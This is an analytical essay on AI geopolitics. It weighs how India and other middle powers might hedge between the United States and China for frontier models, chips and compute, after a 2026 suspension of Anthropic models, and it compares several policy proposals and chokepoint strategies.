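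A downloaded model protects India against a sudden cut-off as well as one trained in India would, and it costs far less. The 64 chips needed to run a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $2.6 million. The better reason to fund Indian laboratories is to gain the ability to make India's next model, which cannot be downloaded. The Vikas rocket engine served India for decades because Indian engineers learned how to make it, and a team that has trained a good medium-sized model would similarly know how to train another. This is a reason to increase the mission's budget, but not to race Anthropic.

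Sahdev argues that the mission should shift spending from computing to data, especially in India's many languages, because computing gets cheaper without Indian help and chips soon become outdated. His argument is strong for small models but weaker for large ones, because the amount of computing that frontier models use has been growing faster than its price has fallen.

### What the government did next

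The government's response was closer to Yadav's position than to Vembu's. Kumar reports that within days of the order, the government asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy. The recommendations could expand the mission or lead to a new programme. On 16 June, Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* (2026) reported support for 12 projects, including Sarvam and BharatGen. BharatGen predates the suspension, since ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, had described it in March as India's sovereign language model.

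The largest sum, 1.27 lakh crore rupees (about $13 billion), went to chip manufacturing through Semicon 2.0, which the cabinet approved in July (Business Today, *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore*, 2026). That is twelve times the AI mission's budget. The program may eventually give India a domestic supplier of some chips, but advanced AI processors are the hardest to make, and China has struggled with them despite spending far more.

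Modi met Macron in Nice two days after the order, and Macron warned of a "temptation to close up the AI models". The Week's *Modi and Macron play nice in Nice* (2026) reported that the two governments adopted an innovation plan running to 2030 and set up a joint working group on AI governance. They must have prepared most of this before the suspension, so it is poor evidence of a change in policy. The agreements also do not give India another source of compute. Whereas France could offer a complete reactor in 1960, it can now offer research partners and Mistral's open models, which run on American chips.

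In November, Business Standard reported that the government might ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. Defence users would probably have to accept weaker models, much as the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre got slower computers when it made a similar choice in 1992.

The same month, Sarvam said it would run open-weight models for customers, including several Chinese ones. Critics asked why a company with subsidised GPUs was building a business on foreign models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, consider the question fair but blame government policy, which in their view picks a few companies without creating an industry around them. Sarvam's plan is practical because customers get a capable model now and nobody in China can withdraw it. But India has kept its distance from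 Chinese technology since 2020, and the government would need to decide which public bodies may use these models.

### Old assets and new ones

| What India could bargain with | During the Cold War | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position as a counterweight to China | Helped win the Tarapur loan | Still has it |
| A rival superpower as supplier | Soviet rocket launches and arms | Lost for AI, since Russia makes no comparable chips |
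| An independent Western supplier | French reactor bid, fuel and rocket engine | Much weaker |
| Engineers | Worked on France's Viking engine in exchange for the technology | Stronger, with a very large developer workforce |
| Scarce minerals | Beryllium and thorium | Some, as mineral processing expands |
| Customers | Too few to make IBM stay | New, among the largest user markets |
| Sites | Thumba and port access | New use, for data centres |

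India's role as a counterweight to China is still the main reason for American interest in the country, but it protects India less than it used to. In 1980 President Carter overruled American nuclear regulators to send fuel to India's Tarapur power plant, partly to avoid pushing India towards Moscow, whereas in 2025 President Trump doubled the tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil.

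India's engineers and customers offset that loss better than its minerals do. In the ISAS brief *India and the United States*, Raja Mohan (2026) argues that Pax Silica and the AI partnership renewed a technology relationship damaged in 2025. He lists India's engineering workforce, data and market among the things that make it indispensable to Washington. American companies need all three, which gives them a reason to lobby their government on India's behalf.

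### Autonomy with one chip supplier

Indian officials still describe their aim as strategic autonomy. At the June summit, Krishnan said, "We are not over-dependent on any one geography" for technology, according to South Asian Herald (2026). That is hard to accept for AI chips, because the mission's GPUs come from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google, all American companies subject to US law.

India leaned towards Washington because the alternatives were poor. Huawei has few chips to export, and India's rivalry with China makes those chips less useful to it. In the bargaining model above, a rival offer worth 60 limited the preferred supplier to asking for 40. If India subtracts 30 from the value of any Chinese offer because it fears spying or a cut-off during a border crisis, its outside option falls to 30, and the American supplier can ask for up to 70. Kazakhstan discounts Chinese offers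 less, which helps explain why it has kept more options open despite being much weaker.

US–China rivalry also makes India more valuable to the United States, which should limit what India gives up by staying non-aligned. India's easy access to chips is consistent with this, as is the November rule that tightened licensing for Malaysia and Singapore but not for India. The 50 per cent US tariff on Indian goods is evidence against it.

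India still decides many questions for itself. It trades with Russia, belongs to BRICS, works with France and has signed nothing in Pax Silica that would stop it from leaving. Staying out of WAICO suited India's own interests, so that decision is weak evidence of American control. The oil concession is stronger evidence, because India changed suppliers under American pressure, which strategic autonomy is supposed to prevent.

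India's position is better in models than in chips. Indian companies can run American, French and Chinese open-weight models on GPUs already in the country, and no foreign government can switch those models off. India's rivalry with China also matters less for models, though hidden faults in Chinese models remain a risk.

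## The argument over whether hedging can work for AI

India can run downloaded models that no foreign government can switch off, but it buys the chips for them from American companies. Writers on middle powers disagree about how dangerous such dependence is and whether dealing with both the United States and China reduces it. Gideon Rachman argues in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller states are already dangerously dependent and that AI will make this worse. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, adds that the rest of the world has little say in how the two powers build, test and govern AI. Others think a middle power can still protect its choices by buying carefully, joining with similar states or controlling something the leading AI powers need.

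### Four courses and the cost of hedging

In February 2026, four months before the suspension of Claude Fable 5, Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) set out four courses for a middle power:

- Specialise in one part of the supply chain, and trade that strength for guaranteed access to models or compute.
- Align with the United States or China in return for better access and lower costs, as the UAE did.
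- Share money, rules and purchasing power with other states, as the EU does.
- Hedge by buying different parts of the system from different countries, and build at home only where independence matters most, such as in defence.

Chatham House thinks open-weight models have made hedging easier, but that it is still technically demanding. A government that combines an American cloud, European privacy software and Chinese hardware needs engineers who can make them work together. It also has to write purchasing rules against closed interfaces and keep checking that suppliers follow them. Otherwise it can become dependent on one supplier without noticing, as its staff learn that supplier's tools and its data piles up in that supplier's format.

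Hedging also carries a political risk, because American, Chinese and European governments may all grow suspicious of a customer that deals with the others. Chatham House therefore recommends it only to states that have money and deep technical expertise and face no immediate threat to their existence, and names Singapore and Japan as examples.

Japan is a poor example of hedging. By Chatham House's own account, it buys Nvidia chips, rents American cloud services, uses American frontier models and builds Japanese-language models at home. It has several suppliers, but none is Chinese, and Japanese customers lost access to Fable 5 in June along with everyone else. Singapore fits better because it hosts companies from both sides. Atlas Institute (2025) cited it as proof that a small state can matter in AI without being independent. However, the November 2026 chip rule tightened licensing for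 Singapore but not for Japan, so Singapore seems to have suffered the political consequences that Chatham House described.

The other courses are also risky. A state that specialises has to guess which companies will matter in the 2030s and then keep them. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, and Chatham House now counts the sale as a major strategic loss for Britain. Chatham House also warns that alignment is a gamble on the chosen superpower's continued goodwill and strength. Sharing requires states to trust one another and accept common discipline, which is difficult for a group as large as the EU.

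### Networks and brokers

Tran argues that non-alignment is harder to sustain now than it was in the Cold War, and describes the world economy as a single network with the United States and China as its two hubs. Cold War states could shelter in fairly separate blocs, but now even the two rivals depend on each other through supply chains, finance and standards bodies.

TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Compute Hierarchy* summarises the theory of "weaponized interdependence" developed by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They argue that a network with hubs puts its other members at risk, because whoever controls a hub can watch what passes through it and cut users off. American cloud companies and AI developers are hubs of this kind.

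Tran also argues that some states can gain from their position between the hubs. Not even its developer can fully explain why a large model behaves as it does, and the United States and China cannot reliably check each other's claims about their systems. Trust therefore has to rest on tests, audits and certificates, much as regulators approve a drug on trial results before anyone fully understands how the drug works. A technically capable state on good terms with both powers could run the tests or write standards that both accept. Tran's candidates are South Korea, Singapore and India, which delay commitments, side with one power only on some questions, and translate between the two sets of rules.

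Waiting makes sense if the American lead is temporary. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on American strategy, describes that lead as a narrow and probably shrinking window for shaping how AI spreads. If so, Washington has reason to offer good terms soon, and buyers who wait may get better ones.

The broker argument is fairly convincing about influence over rules, but it does not show that brokers get better access to technology. Customers in all three of Tran's countries lost Fable 5 in June. The closest thing to a successful broker is Britain's AI Security Institute, which regained early access to American models because it can test them well. But Britain is an American ally, not a go-between, and British companies gained nothing from the exception. India is an unlikely broker because China would hardly accept mediation by a country whose soldiers it fought in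 2020.

### Speed of progress and the size of the gap

Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, argue that the right strategy depends on how fast the strongest models improve and on the "frontier premium", their term for how far those models are ahead of open or cheap alternatives. These two variables produce four possible worlds. Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium. The placement of the other three below is inferred from their names.

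| | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| Slow progress | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group has models that others cannot copy. Developers have learned to prevent distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers), and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has the motive and the means to ration the best systems. Under the bargaining model, this would hurt a hedger badly. If the best American model is worth 100 to a buyer and a free download is worth 90, the American side can demand at most 10 in money or conditions. If the download is worth only 30, it can demand up to 70. Winter-Levy and his colleagues advise some middle powers to find a place in the supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

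The same model suggests how a hedger would fare in the other worlds. Under Tiered Access, a hedger would depend just as much on American permission, and its Chinese ties might put it in a lower tier. But slow progress would give it time to negotiate and Chinese developers time to catch up. In Transform or Die, American and Chinese AI models would be nearly equal, so it could use either, and its main problem would be adapting its economy fast enough. It would still need new chips, which Washington could refuse. Hedging would be easiest in Adopt for Advantage, because cheap AI models would be good and last year's would still be useful.

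The Carnegie paper warns that the variables are linked, since heavy spending on compute may speed up progress and widen the lead. The world may also move from one scenario to another. The paper therefore favours strategies that help in several scenarios, above all finding leverage in the supply chain.

In AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that the leading powers can keep their AI systems to themselves if the technology's value is mainly military. If its value is mainly economic, they have to share it, because a lead is worth little until companies use the technology, ideally in allied countries too. Both motives played a part in June 2026, when officials restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on security grounds and Anthropic was eager to settle because it was losing business.

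The size of the gap is therefore central to the dispute. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, argues that the United States and China are racing for supremacy while everyone else needs only models that are good enough. Open models provide these because they catch up with the leading models within months, which Späth calls a "rubber-band dynamic". ORF Middle East, a think tank, already considers Chinese open-weight models sufficient for most business work. In contrast, the scenario study *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most AI research, the best AI will also improve fastest, so the leader's advantage will keep growing.

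So far the evidence is closer to Späth's view. Tran cites a lag of five to twelve months for open models, while Epoch AI has found an average of about four months since January 2026. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but they don't show the gap widening. Kimi K3.1 Pro also overtook Fable 5 within five months of Fable's release. In cyber defence, however, the lag is six to seven months, and American companies and officials have restricted access most in this area. At the end of 2026, a middle power probably faces something like Transform or Die in office work and Chokepoint World in cyber defence.

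### Buying access instead of building models

Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, but that trying to build it would be a mistake.

In *Import Imperatives* (February 2026), Leicht argues that adequate models are not enough, because small differences between models could decide who wins. Companies with weaker AI could lose customers to foreign rivals, ministries could be overwhelmed by legal challenges and regulatory filings written with better tools, and network defenders could face attackers with stronger models. But middle powers lack the capital, energy and chips to build leading models of their own, and even their most ambitious plans aim at the computing capacity America had a year earlier. He also thinks national champions can do harm, because governments are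 tempted to protect them by pushing ministries and firms to use inferior products.

A government should therefore sign long-term agreements with several developers that cover both its own use and its companies'. Leicht distinguishes three risks, each with its own remedy:

| What the supplier might do | Leicht's remedy |
|---|---|
| Raise prices or offer a weaker model | Use software and data centres that can switch between developers |
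| Ration access when compute is scarce | Buy from data centres in several countries, and build some at home |
| Cut access off entirely | Keep secure domestic systems for national security, and a weaker allied developer such as Mistral as a fallback |

In *Cut Off* (May 2026), Leicht predicted that security fears, scarce compute and government control would soon limit access to frontier models. The American order came a month later. He proposed that allied countries offer American companies sites and cheap power for data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models. If a company broke its promise, the host could cut off the power, making the data centre useless. Companies with that much to lose would also lobby Washington against restrictions.

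This is better protection than India had at Tarapur, because the host would hold something the supplier wanted. But the June order came from a government, and a company obeying its own government has not chosen to break its contract. Russia's foreign ministry gave India much the same excuse in 1993, when Russia withdrew the rocket engine technology. Cutting the power would also lose the host money, and perhaps computing capacity that its own firms were using. Lobbying takes time, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access within hours.

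In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra attacks the whole approach, arguing that Europe would be giving American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks only to deepen its own dependence. She objects especially to Leicht's more recent suggestion that Europe combine its industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. The hold-up problem gives her argument some support, since a factory that has shared its data with an American developer cannot take it back and would have less to offer in the next negotiation. But if Leicht is right that companies without the best models will lose to those that have them, refusing may leave European industry worse off.

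Leicht concedes that "playing both sides" between the United States and China will suit some states, but he prefers the United States as a partner and doubts that China will keep giving away strong models once other countries depend on them. Alibaba's decision not to release the weights of Qwen4-Max supports his doubt, though states would still have the models they had already downloaded.

### Building together

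No middle power can afford a frontier developer of its own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent and expected American companies to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure that year. It proposed that middle powers, which the Oxford Martin School calls "bridge powers", pool their resources. It calculated that the existing and planned computing capacity of European and other middle powers would probably be enough to train frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment.

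Leicht's *The Moonshot* (June 2026) describes a joint project that middle powers would need to keep up. Governments would have to fund it because middle powers' capital markets are too shallow. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of an interview, puts the cost at $500 billion over four years. The money would go to a body run like a private AI company, with hired engineers and as little interference as possible.

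That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of the more than $700 billion that five American companies expected to invest in 2026. Half of it, spent on chips at $40,000 each, would buy about 1.6 million Nvidia B300s a year, more than a quarter of Nvidia's estimated 2026 output. Washington would have to let Nvidia sell them. Leicht expects Washington to respond with tariffs, less intelligence sharing or a block on chip exports, and thinks only a committed bloc could hold out.

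Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends a less confrontational approach it calls "modular sovereignty". Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would share large training runs, compute and testing, while each country kept control of how it used the results. They would not try to match the leaders. Brookings sees the best opening in AI for factories and machines, where American companies are less dominant. China is already strong there, with 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so the group should concentrate on hospitals, power grids, ports and similar systems, where a buyer may refuse a Chinese controller at any price. Governments would promise to buy from one another's suppliers, giving those companies reliable customers.

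Some middle powers already build their own AI models. South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Japan's Noetra project has attracted 44 investors and is building models for robots and factories. But Noetra plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still delay the project. Brookings suggests that middle powers stockpile chips, keep their software portable and use open-weight models as a fallback.

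Funding is a serious weakness of this plan too. Brookings estimates that the plan would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, against the tens of billions that governments can plausibly provide now. This modest plan may therefore cost nearly as much as Leicht's ambitious one. In early 2025 the EU hoped to raise 20 billion euros for AI "gigafactories", but the tender it opened in July 2026 offered at most 10 billion in public money.

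A joint supplier could also help hedgers outside the group, much as France's reactor bid helped India in 1960. Kazakhstan or Indonesia could buy from it, or cite it as an alternative when bargaining with Washington. The group's members would mostly be American allies, though, and Brookings expects the United States to press them through chip licences and security ties. Brookings also points out that the draft American letter against "duplicative" initiatives was broad enough to cover projects unrelated to China.

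### Who holds the chokepoints

A chokepoint is a stage of production that a few suppliers control and that buyers cannot quickly replace. Close American partners hold the strongest chokepoints for AI.

| Asset | Main holders | Why it is hard to use |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machines | Netherlands | The first victims would be chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea |
| Manufacturing of the best chips | Taiwan | Taiwan depends on American support against China |
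| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | American companies are major customers, and American troops help defend the country |
| Chipmaking equipment and materials | Japan | Buyers may learn to make their own |
| Processing of critical minerals | China | A middle power does not control it |
| Uranium | Kazakhstan | Canada and others also sell it |
| Cheap power and sites for data centres | Gulf states, Canada, Nordic countries | Hosts compete with one another |

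In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes that states pool these assets to bargain for access to frontier models before spending $500 billion to build their own. If bargaining failed, the same group could then build them. But he admits that ASML, whose lithography machines have no substitute, has given the Netherlands almost no leverage over American export controls. Washington can always retaliate in trade, finance or defence. He hopes a group could withstand this better than one state, although the United States could also pick off its members one by one.

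Timing is another problem. An American order can cut off a model within hours, but a Dutch embargo on new lithography machines would leave machines already installed running, and American AI developers might not notice a shortage of chips for a year or more. If ASML also stopped repairing machines, the effect would come sooner, but this would also hurt Samsung, and the plan needs South Korea in the group.

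A state that uses a chokepoint can also lose it. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own industry to replace them (Liu 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). Liu wants small groups of states to make products together instead, so that each depends on the others and none can easily cut the rest off. Brookings also opposes threats to withhold lithography machines or memory chips, but argues that American dependence on them should make Washington more restrained.

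Other writers want middle powers to be tougher. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that they be willing to side with China and stop sending AI chips to the United States if Washington denies them the AI they need for their security. This would make hedging an open threat, which is more believable for models than for computing power because Chinese models are free to download but Huawei has few chips to export. The states with the most valuable chips and machines also rely on American protection, so carrying out the threat would be very damaging to them.

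Non-aligned states have much weaker chokepoints. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) locates the critical-mineral bottlenecks outside the democratic world, but China holds most of the power over them. Kazakhstan's minerals give it some leverage, though American buyers could turn elsewhere. According to Liu, Vietnam hopes to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1 to 8 per cent within ten years, which would still not make it hard to replace.

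Chatham House thinks energy could become the main limit on AI by 2030 and may give middle powers more leverage than anything else they have. The Gulf states would benefit most. Energy usually only helps a host attract investment, since companies can build their next data centre in another country, but the host gains some power over a centre once it is running. The states most free to hedge therefore mostly sell things that buyers can get elsewhere, while the states with the strongest chokepoints are tied to Washington by defence.

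### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The argument depends largely on whether the gap between open and closed models grows. The best evidence would be tests with secret questions and measures of cyber skill. If open models stay within about six months of closed ones on both, Späth's case for good-enough AI will look strong. A lag of more than a year would favour Leicht's view and a rush to secure guaranteed access.

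Even if the gap between frontier and open models stayed stable, it would still be unclear how much a lag of a few months matters. Researchers could compare similar companies, some using frontier models and others open ones, to see whether the first group wins customers from the second. Leicht expects that it will, at least where competition is fierce. If the difference is small, most middle powers could hedge over models without losing much and save their bargaining for chips.

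The next American restriction will test Leicht's idea that countries can host American data centres in exchange for access to American models. The exchange would work if host countries with written guarantees kept their access while others lost it. The June order doesn't show whether it works, because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

American licensing decisions would show whether hedging carries a penalty. Singapore and Kazakhstan both want advanced chips and both deal with China. If they wait much longer for licenses than comparable countries without such ties, the political penalty Chatham House describes is real. Whether Noetra and Europe's gigafactories can buy their Nvidia chips without new conditions would similarly show how much independence Washington will tolerate in its allies.

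Supporters of chokepoint bargaining need an example of a state that won a written promise of access by threatening to withhold something, and supporters of the broker thesis need a US-China agreement that relies on a third country's tests.
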